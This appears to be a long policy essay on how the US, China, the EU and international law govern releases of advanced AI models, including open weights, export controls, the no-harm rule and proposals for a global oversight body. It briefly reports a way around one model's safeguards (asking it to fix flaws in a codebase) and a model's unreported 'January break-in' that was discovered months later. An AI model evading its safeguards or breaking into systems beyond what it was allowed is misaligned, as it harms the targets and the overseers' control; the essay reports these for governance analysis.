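Governments have few rules yet about AI agents' permissions. Most of their powers apply earlier, when a company sells a model abroad, lets foreigners use it or publishes its weights. The United States, China and the European Union use these powers differently. The most dramatic use of them so far involved hosted models, whose weights had never left their developer.

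### The eighteen-day shutdown

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technologies abroad. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that particular items now need such a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

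According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but left its less powerful models running.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understands that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

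Anthropic's broader objection is reasonable, although the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down and the government may have known more than it shared. Every provider's safeguards have some narrow gaps, so if one gap justifies a recall, hardly any advanced model could stay on the market. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

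The Commerce Department first authorised release to specific trusted partners. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the department ended the directive on 30 June. Anthropic could then offer the models to everyone again.

The shutdown, like a release, affected people abroad who had no say in it. If the hospital in Peru had been using Fable 5 to check its software, it would have lost the tool overnight because of a letter sent in Washington. Four days into the shutdown, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with weak safeguards. For the next two weeks, both attackers and defenders could use GLM-5.2, but most foreign defenders could not use Fable 5, an American model with strong safeguards and monitoring.

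Whatever the merits of the directive, the government was able to reverse it, which nobody can do with the publication of a model's weights.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Its legal basis is open to question. A person who uses a hosted model receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's server, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported.

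### American rules on published weights

An earlier American rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, focused on the weights themselves. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It exempted all published weights because officials had concluded that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time.

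The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. A strong open release could therefore free some closed models from control without any change in their capabilities. The same kind of moving baseline weakens DeepSeek's release policy.

Under this rule, a company would have needed permission to send its weights privately to a firm in India but not to publish them for the whole world. Export law generally leaves published information alone, because a licence can't stop foreigners from getting what anyone can already read. That reasoning makes sense for weights that are already public, but much less sense for the decision to publish them, since a government can't prevent criminals from getting a copy afterwards.

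The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it. With the rule gone and the June directive no longer in effect, American developers appear to face no standing export rule against publishing weights.

In 2026 the federal government's review of AI risks reopened the question of whether to restrict open-weight models. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones, and technology companies campaigned against any such limits. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies that a ban would be "a terrible idea", but argues that open-weight models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk. This position is better because a review can affect an open-weight model only before publication, so exempting these models would remove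 the check where mistakes are hardest to correct.

Some American states have their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts letting others modify and copy a model as deployment, so it still applies to developers who publish weights. But each developer writes its own plan and decides how much risk is acceptable.

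### China's draft export list

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power.

China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports two more proposed bans, on models trained on "core data", the category that China protects most strictly, and on high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central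 government work.

The draft also contains numerical thresholds. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gives three examples: training that took more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. It is unclear from the post whether a model has to meet one or all of these. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes restrictions as starting at 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, with nearly 3 trillion, is above that threshold.

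A top-ten ranking has the same weakness as the American rule, because a model can drop to eleventh place without becoming any safer. The ministry also intends to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but is riskier as a safety rule, since an old model can still be used to break into the systems of a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

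Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how the model reaches people abroad. 谢 and 黄 quote the ministry's explanation, which for a restricted model comes to this:

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Not a technology export |
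| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the catalogue |

China would not restrict online access, whereas the June directive in the United States cut it off. The Chinese approach is easier to defend on safety grounds because a company that hosts a model can monitor its users and withdraw their access.

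The treatment of publication is harder to defend. Publishing a model's weights needs only an automatic licence, which lets the exporter go ahead almost as soon as it has reported the export. A Chinese developer would have to apply for an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one bank in Kenya, but could get permission almost at once to publish the model's weights to everyone, including criminals. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, and it also wants to help poorer countries build up their own AI. Those are real benefits, but an automatic licence gives officials little chance to check whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

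The proposed bans might still stop some releases. Much would depend on whether officials applied the ban on malicious-code technology to a general-purpose model that can also write attack code, such as GLM-5.3. The draft would not affect GLM-5.3 itself, because its weights are already public. The government has considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

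### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

Only one part of the Chinese proposal has taken effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also applies to exports that were already under way. Companies mainly have to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

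Within a week, 玉渊谭天 announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The ministry's announcement describes a duty to submit information and sets out no procedure for approving or refusing a release, although the headline of ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) makes the registration sound like official approval. The main items on the form don't include safety test results. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration didn't give the company its first access to foreign markets.

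Registration could still be useful. If a serious flaw turned up in a model that a Chinese company had licensed to twenty foreign firms, the ministry would know which firms to warn, though it would have no list of the people who had downloaded the weights.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not announced a final catalogue, so the bans, licences and thresholds remain proposals, and companies must keep registering until the final version takes effect.

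### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that places safety duties on providers of open-weight models across a whole market. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and publishing a model's weights for download counts as offering it. Z.ai therefore has duties under the Act if people in France can download its models, but the Commission, the EU's executive, would find it harder to enforce those duties against a company in Beijing than against one in Paris.

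The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figures. The Commission can also classify models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if they have comparable abilities.

The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that put their models on the market before August 2025 have until August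 2027 to comply.

These rules don't require a developer to get the Commission's permission before publishing a model. The developer assesses its own model and can then put the weights online. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order could end public access to a hosted model the same day, but copies of an open-weight model would remain even if the developer took down its own page. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) made this criticism of existing rules generally in *Beyond the Binary*.

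The EU AI Act's safety duties for developers would also usually not apply to someone who removes a model's safeguards. Under guidance the European Commission published in 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less than that, though it may break other laws.

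The differences between the three systems look like this:

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two hosted models in June 2026; no standing federal export rule on weights | In the draft, very large or highly ranked models and some with sensitive data or skills | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Published weights | Exempt under the rescinded 2025 rule | Outside the draft if already public; automatic licence for new releases | Covered, with full duties if the model poses systemic risk |
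| Whose safety counts | Mainly that of the United States | Mainly that of China, though officials also mention humanity | Mainly that of people in the EU |
| After release | The government may cut off hosted access, as it did in June | Registration records who received a licensed model, but not who downloaded one | Developers report incidents, and the Commission can order a withdrawal |

### Control after the download

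Governments can still make published weights harder to find and use. Khawam argues that export controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints", the places that many users have to pass through. The obvious candidates are download sites, cloud companies and chips.

A download site can delete a model and its altered versions. Hugging Face, one such site, is run by an American company, so the US government could probably make it remove a dangerous model, and many people would then never come across it. But Chinese sites also host models, and people can send each other the files directly. Removal works best in the first hours after publication, before many copies exist, but testers know least about the model then.

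Cloud companies matter for longer because most people have to rent the hardware for the largest models. A cloud company can check who its customers are and close an attacker's account. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, opposes export controls on open models but argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. People who disagree about publishing weights could therefore agree on duties for these companies.

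Some American proposals would go much further. A commentary in Lawfare mentions a plan to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Liability for every Chinese model would hurt honest customers along with criminals. A clinic in Lima that rents an American server to run GLM-5.3 would have to find another host, while a criminal group could move to one that checks its customers less. A duty to check customers and respond to signs of an attack would interfere less with ordinary use. But a cloud company can't always see what a customer's programs are doing, and inspecting everything would take away the privacy that many people want from an open-weight model.

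Chip controls affect who can train the next strong model. AsiaOne reports that limits on selling advanced American chips to China have helped American developers stay ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. The limits do much less to prevent misuse of published weights, because a criminal group can cheaply rent enough computing power for an attack almost anywhere. A chip shortage would be a bigger obstacle to someone who wanted to run thousands of copies at once.

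None of these measures affects a person who already has the files and suitable hardware. Most countries also can't use them without help. Hugging Face, several of the largest cloud companies and the leading chip designers are based in the United States, and China has its own download sites and clouds. Peru, for example, can punish a criminal on its territory, but if an attack comes from a server in another country, Peru has to ask that country's government or the hosting company to stop it.

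### Do any of these rules count harm to foreigners?

The laws behind these rules don't require a government to give harm abroad the same weight as harm at home. American export law exists to serve the country's own security and foreign policy. Cremean (2026), in a law journal article on AI and export controls, describes the aim as balancing innovation, technological advantage and security, and worries that adversaries will use American AI to strengthen their armies and economies. A second Lawfare commentary criticises the belief that the United States can win most of the economic gains from AI by keeping its best models for itself. A government can pursue that balance or those gains without considering the effect on safety in other countries, for example at a hospital in Peru.

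The June directive treated all foreigners as a possible source of danger, even those in allied countries and those working for Anthropic. American law lets officials consider effects on other countries as part of foreign policy, and a government might do so to keep its allies' trust. But people in those countries have no right to demand it.

The Chinese government comes closest to stating a wider purpose. Its spokesperson justified the proposed controls partly by warning that malicious groups could use such technology to harm "人类共同安全" (the common security of humanity). This justification doesn't require the ministry to measure the danger to other countries before it lets a developer publish, and the automatic licence for open releases would leave little time to do so.

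The EU AI Act defines systemic risk mainly in terms of effects on the Union's market and on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. It doesn't require developers to count the harm their models might do in other countries, such as Peru or Kenya. In practice, its duties protect people there too, because a developer that makes its weights safer for Europeans publishes the same weights for everyone.

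California's law has the most open wording. It defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, and doesn't require the victims to be Californian or American. A developer following the law should therefore consider disasters abroad in its safety plan. But the law doesn't require the developer to give foreigners any say, or require the state to refuse a release that endangers them.

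These limits matter less for a danger that threatens everyone, such as a pandemic, because a government that wants to protect its own people has good reason to stop one from starting abroad. They matter more when the risk is concentrated in other countries. For example, a new open-weight model might be unusually good at attacking the patient-record program from Lima, which no hospital in Europe, China or the United States uses. Regulators in those places could follow their own rules perfectly and never test for that ability. The hospital could have emailed the Chinese ministry during its public consultation, but the announcement didn't commit officials to reply or to take the hospital's patients into account.

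## What does international law already require?

A hospital in Peru can't demand that a Chinese ministry consider its patients, but Peru's government may be able to, because states owe one another certain duties. Some of these duties come from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and others from customary international law, which binds states generally because they follow its rules and accept them as law. The customary rule most relevant to AI releases is the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which developed from a dispute over smoke that crossed a border.

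### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The two governments took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Lawyers call the general principle the no-harm rule.

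The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, stated a broader version in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The court never established who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. A state can be responsible for failing to stop harm that somebody else causes. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) draws two conditions for this responsibility from the case: the state must know of the danger, and reasonable action must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm.

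In July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the no-harm rule to greenhouse gases. It did so in an advisory opinion, which doesn't bind states itself but explains the law that does. Some governments had argued that the rule covers only direct damage across a border, like the smoke from Trail. The court disagreed and made several findings that would matter for AI if the same law applies:

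- The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more care a state must take.
- Many acts by different states and companies can together create a significant risk, even if each seems insignificant alone.
- A state may not ignore plausible signs of danger because the science is still uncertain.

Under the second finding, a government couldn't defend a long series of model releases just by showing that each one added little risk. But the court was discussing the environment, and lawyers disagree about how far its reasoning applies outside that field.

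### Reasonable care, not a guarantee

The no-harm rule requires a state to act with due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to prevent harm. It doesn't make the state responsible for every injury that starts on its territory. If China had a model thoroughly tested and required sensible precautions, but a criminal still found a way to misuse it, China wouldn't necessarily have broken the rule.

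The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts who write down and develop international law. Its *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) describes the standard of care as that expected of a good government. A rich state with capable regulators has to do more than a poor one, and any state has to take more care over a more dangerous activity.

A government can't excuse itself by citing its own weak laws. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy armed and used to attack Northern merchant ships. Britain later argued before an arbitration tribunal that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral country's duty to amend inadequate laws. A government that said it had no legal power to stop a company from publishing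 model weights could face the same objection, although the *Alabama* case concerned the special duties of neutral countries in wartime.

### Six months to reply

The commission's 2001 articles set out a procedure for applying the general duty to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in other states. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. Their definition of risk combines likelihood with severity and includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used similar wording in a resolution on areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

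This definition fits the biological risks of AI. If Greenblatt's rough estimate of the added pandemic risk is right, that risk would probably be large enough for the articles to apply, even though in most years no such pandemic would occur.

The test is also objective. It depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer's ignorance is no excuse. Because the British and American institutes published their findings about Kimi K3 before its weights came out, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could plausibly say that nobody could have known about the model's hacking ability.

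Suppose China applied the articles to its next powerful open-weight model:

| Step | What China would have to do | Why an open-weight model makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Make the developer get permission before publishing, and again before a major change | Strangers can change the published model without permission |
| Risk assessment | Ensure that someone assesses the possible harm abroad, and have an authority evaluate the result | The assessment would have to cover altered versions |
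| Notification | Warn the states likely to be affected, share the technical information and wait up to six months for a reply | Almost every state may be affected, and some test results could help attackers |
| Consultation | Discuss precautions in good faith if another state asks | Some governments may want the release that others oppose |
| Later exchange of information | Pass on what it learns about the danger | Nobody knows who has copies |

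This is much stricter than the national rules now in force. Six months is a long time for an AI company, and a competitor in another country might publish something just as good in that time. A wait in only one country would therefore give defenders much less protection than a wait everywhere.

Peru could not veto the release. If the talks failed, China could still authorise it, but would have to take Peru's interests into account. Both governments should consider factors including the benefits of the activity, the cost of precautions and whether the developer could achieve the same results by other means. For an AI model, those means might include hosting it instead of releasing the weights, or giving vetted defenders early access. Peru might ask for time to update hospital equipment, while Kenya might want the weights sooner for its own developers.

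A state that received no warning could request one if it gave documented reasons for concern. It could also ask China to suspend the activity for a reasonable period during the talks. A suspension would help only before publication. China could withhold information vital to its national security or needed to protect industrial secrets, but it would still have to share as much as it could, such as a general description of the risk. Since AI companies and governments guard details of their best models, states would probably use this exception often.

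States have never turned the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm into a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They still carry weight because the International Court of Justice cited the commission's commentary in its climate opinion and, in environmental cases, treats risk assessment, and sometimes notification, as part of due diligence.

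### Do the articles cover publishing a model?

A state has much the same duty when the developer is a private company. The articles require the state to set suitable rules and apply them, not to run the activity itself. After a 1986 fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The climate opinion likewise holds a state responsible for its own failure to regulate, so nobody has to prove that the company acted on the state's behalf.

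The commission expected most activities to affect only a few states, but suggested sharing information through an international organisation when many are involved. A developer's government could then send one notice instead of nearly two hundred. The International Court of Justice held that states owe their climate duties to the whole international community, so any state may demand that another stop a breach and promise not to repeat it, even if it can't claim compensation for itself. The court based this on a shared interest in places such as the atmosphere and the high seas, so extending it to AI would require further argument.

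A more serious obstacle is that the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The commission added these words to exclude damage from monetary or social policy. Under its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality and the harm must follow from it "in response to a natural law". A bursting dam clearly meets both conditions, but uploading a model's files fits them poorly. A lawyer could argue that publishing a model qualifies because a resulting disease or blackout would be physical, but the commentary requires more than a physical result.

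In the commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the chance of an accidental explosion but not somebody's decision to use the weapons in war, because that decision isn't a physical consequence of storing them. By the same reasoning, the articles probably don't cover a criminal's decision to use GLM-5.3 against a hospital. An agent that damaged foreign power stations after its owner lost control would be closer to the accidental explosion, though the owner's state would still have to show that software has the required physical quality before accepting the comparison.

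The older no-harm cases are more promising for misuse because they held states responsible for harm that others carried out. Albania was liable for mines that someone else had laid in the Corfu Channel, and Britain for attacks by the *Alabama*, whose targets the Confederacy chose. But Albania knew about a particular danger in its own waters, whereas a government that allows a company to publish weights knows only that some unknown person may misuse them, perhaps from another country where it has no power to act.

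States could remove the doubt by agreeing that certain releases count. The commission left them free to specify activities in regional or bilateral agreements. It decided against writing its own list because technology would soon make one outdated and because an activity's danger depends on how and where people carry it out. Anyone setting a compute threshold for AI models faces the same difficulty.

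### What lawyers still dispute

In 2025, the International Law Commission began a study of due diligence across international law and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, to lead it. According to a summary of her lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026), scholars used to treat due diligence as a duty in its own right but now tend to see it as a standard of care attached to some other duty.

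Under the older view, a state might owe other countries a duty to take reasonable care over any serious danger from its territory, including one from a model release. Under the newer view, Peru would first have to identify a duty that covers the danger, and no treaty contains a duty written for model weights.

Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the commission, suggested in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that the no-harm rule be treated as the broad foundation and the duty of prevention as its more detailed form in environmental law. Requirements such as an impact assessment would belong to the duty of prevention. If the commission accepts this approach, a release might fall under the no-harm rule while the steps in the table remain optional.

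Oyarzábal also warned that applying environmental rules in other fields could distort them. An earlier study by the International Law Association ended because its members couldn't find a workable method for comparing fields. But the statement also supports a stricter duty in one respect, since better technology raises the standard for what a state ought to know. A government with its own AI testing institute would struggle to claim it couldn't have foreseen a model's abilities.

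Writers on AI have been cautious too. According to a commentary in Just Security, states "arguably" have a duty to exercise care when they allow developers to build and deploy AI agents on their territory. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that researchers have done much more work on preventing AI harm than on deciding who should pay for it, and outlines a global system of accountability and compensation.

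It seems arguable that existing international law applies to publishing weights. A government that knowingly allowed a release with a plausible risk of disaster, without trying to assess that risk, would be difficult to defend under the no-harm rule. It would be much harder to show that existing law requires the same government to notify other countries, such as Peru, and wait six months.

### Weapons treaties and cyber norms

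The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Each member must also prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, including anyone who uses an AI model to make such a weapon. The convention doesn't mention AI, and a general-purpose model is not itself a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. Its members also promise to share scientific information for peaceful purposes, which supporters of open models could cite.

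Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw helping with such attempts. Members must also control related materials, including technology on their national control lists. The resolution doesn't require any state to list the weights of a dangerous biology model, but if a state did, its duty to control listed technology could extend to them.

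The main UN commitments on cyberattacks are voluntary. In 2015, a group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. As UNIDIR explains, a 2021 report added that a state should take reasonable steps once it is aware of such an act or has received notice of one in good faith. The state doesn't have to monitor all activity on its networks.

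Suppose a criminal in Romania downloads GLM-5.3 and attacks the hospital in Peru. Peru could notify Romania, where the attack comes from, but the norm would give Peru little basis to complain to China. Another of the 2015 norms, that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious cyber tools, is more relevant to the release itself. Governments would probably disagree about whether a general-purpose model that also helps defenders counts as such a tool.

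| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Customary no-harm rule | Yes, on states generally | Unsettled outside environmental harm |
| 2001 articles | Only where they reflect customary law | Probably not, if the danger is deliberate misuse |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, on its members | Not directly |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, on all UN members | Possibly, if the technology is on a control list |
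| UN cyber norms | No, though some states consider the duty of due diligence binding | Possibly, if the model counts as a malicious tool |

### Why compensation can't replace prevention

A state can break a duty of prevention before anyone gets hurt, for example by failing to assess a serious risk. To get compensation, however, Peru would have to show that the breach caused its losses through what the International Court of Justice calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus".

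The court thinks states could meet this standard even for climate damage, and it doesn't excuse a state just because other causes contributed. But with AI, investigators would first have to identify the model the attacker used. The developer's government could then use the argument about marginal risk as a legal defence, replying that a similar model was already available.

If the government had taken reasonable care, it would not be in breach and so would owe no compensation for one. The International Law Commission's 2006 draft principles address harm that occurs anyway, and aim to have the operator of a hazardous activity compensate the victims. But they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so they also cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. They define the operator as whoever controls the activity when the accident happens. With an open-weight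 model, that would usually be the person who downloaded it, not the company that published it.

Peru might also have a good claim but no court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts that authority for disputes in general.

Compensation can still work for ordinary losses. A large company could pay for a hospital's ruined computers, and the prospect of paying might make it more careful. But the losses from a catastrophe may be far greater than everything the company owns.

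Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 30 million people. At $100,000 per death, which is low by the standards of many courts, compensation would total $3 trillion. The expected cost to the world is 0.1% of that, or $3 billion. But a developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is only $10 million. If it expected to earn $50 million from the release, it would still expect a profit, even if the law held it liable for every death.

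Making the government pay would raise the limit, but few governments spend $3 trillion in a year. Insurance would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay. No amount of money could undo the deaths, which is why the commission calls prevention the preferred policy. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim, so a developer that considered only its legal liability would count the cost of the disaster as zero.

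## What could a global body govern while leaving the rest to states?

Under existing law, each government mostly judges for itself whether it has taken enough care over a release, and no international office reviews that judgment beforehand. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating a body to set standards for the most advanced models, verify compliance and call states together when AI crossed agreed levels of ability. In November, the UN Secretary-General, speaking in Barbados, urged governments to develop a framework within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026).

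Neither call settles how much power such a body should have. It might only collect accident reports, or it might be able to forbid a company from publishing a model.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What it could achieve | What the body would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Collect incident reports | Warn others before they repeat a mistake | What the model did, with which permissions, and how people noticed |
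| Run common evaluations | Let governments compare models on the same tests | How the model behaves, and sometimes how it works inside |
| Set thresholds | Pick out the few models that need attention | Training compute and test results for leading models |
| Require notice before a release | Give other countries time to prepare or object | The planned date, the form of release and the test results |
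| Certify national regulators | Discourage developers from moving to lax countries | Each country's rules and how well it enforces them |
| Authorise or block releases | Stop a dangerous release before copies spread | All the important evidence, including some the developer would rather keep secret |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to agree on, and Guterres wants it to cover near misses too. It could have helped in 2026. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its model's January break-in at once, instead of discovering it in August, AISI might have thought harder about giving agents open internet access in July. But reports come after the event, so they can't prevent the first release that goes badly wrong.

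Shared evaluations would make it harder for a company to choose a test that flatters its model. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that testers can do some evaluations just by questioning a model, while others require access to its internal workings. Companies and their governments will resist giving foreign officials that access.

To set a threshold, the body has to know how efficiently developers can train models. It could estimate this from the computing power they used and the scores their models reached, without learning their methods.

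A duty to give notice could change what happens even though it wouldn't let the body refuse anything. With two months instead of eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the British and American institutes could have run more tests, and hospitals could have installed more updates.

Only the last power lets the body stop a release that the developer's own government supports. Mistakes in using this power could also do the most harm, for example by keeping a useful model from defenders who need it.

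### Can anyone check?

Ho and colleagues describe three levels of monitoring. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report on themselves. In aviation and shipping, international organisations audit countries' rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and some people want similar inspections of large data centres. Countries are less willing to accept more intrusive monitoring.

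Experts disagree about how well such checks could work for AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced models can be verified and independently audited. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, however, warns that some of the difficulties may have no technical solution.

What a global body could govern depends partly on the technology's physical form. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspections. Thousands of advanced chips in one building are easier to find than model weights, which can fit on a few hard drives. An inspector therefore couldn't be sure that a company hadn't secretly passed its weights to someone.

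Open publication is much easier to detect, because the developer wants people to find the model. A body that governed only public releases would rarely have to search for violations. Its difficulty would be judging how dangerous a model is before its release.

Some proposals would control AI development as well as releases. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would shut down some AI research, though its drafters call many of their numerical limits guesses. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reconsiders an international monopoly on the technology, an idea from the early nuclear era. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many developers, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. Neither proposal would leave most AI policy to states, as it is now.

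### The three-layer plan

Stauffacher, whose July 2026 paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation appeared in the first section, tries to keep the binding part small. The model is banking after 2008, when governments agreed on common rules for the few banks whose failure could endanger everyone. The plan for AI has three layers:

- **A binding core.** States would negotiate a treaty covering loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm.
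- **Voluntary technical cooperation.** Safety institutes and standards organisations would share test methods, use a common format for incident reports and agree on how developers should document models. Countries could also accept one another's safety assessments, which would save developers from repeating them.
- **National discretion.** Each state would keep control of everything else, including deployment, online content, data, public purchasing and industrial policy.

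States would negotiate the core through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside promises of access for poorer countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

The plan is clearer about which systems the core would cover than about what it would require of developers. It doesn't specify whether they would have to test a covered model, give notice or wait for permission. This matters because a government could accept a duty to share test results but still refuse to let foreigners veto a release.

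### What would the threshold catch?

Stauffacher proposes covering models that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and have shown "demonstrated capability well beyond the prior state of the art". The range leaves negotiators room to choose a number. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ and more than three years to reach 10²⁷.

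The lower figure matches the thresholds in California's law and China's draft export list, and is ten times the EU's. Stauffacher sets it high so that the core leaves out most general-purpose models. The capability condition also makes sense, because a developer can use a lot of computing power to train a mediocre model.

But the amount of computing used in training is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years, partly because of better algorithms. Stauffacher accepts this problem and proposes regular reviews. Reviews wouldn't help with a small model trained specially on dangerous biological data, because its training might never come near 10²⁶ operations.

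The capability condition creates a more serious problem for open weights. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so they are hardly ever well beyond the state of the art. Read literally, the condition would bring a hosted model into the core when it first reached a dangerous ability but leave out an open-weight model that reached the same ability months later, even though only the open-weight release would be impossible to reverse.

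A fixed level of ability would work better. The treaty could cover any model that can break into a well-secured company network without human help, regardless of how many other models can already do so. It could also set a lower level for open weights than for hosted models, since nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released.

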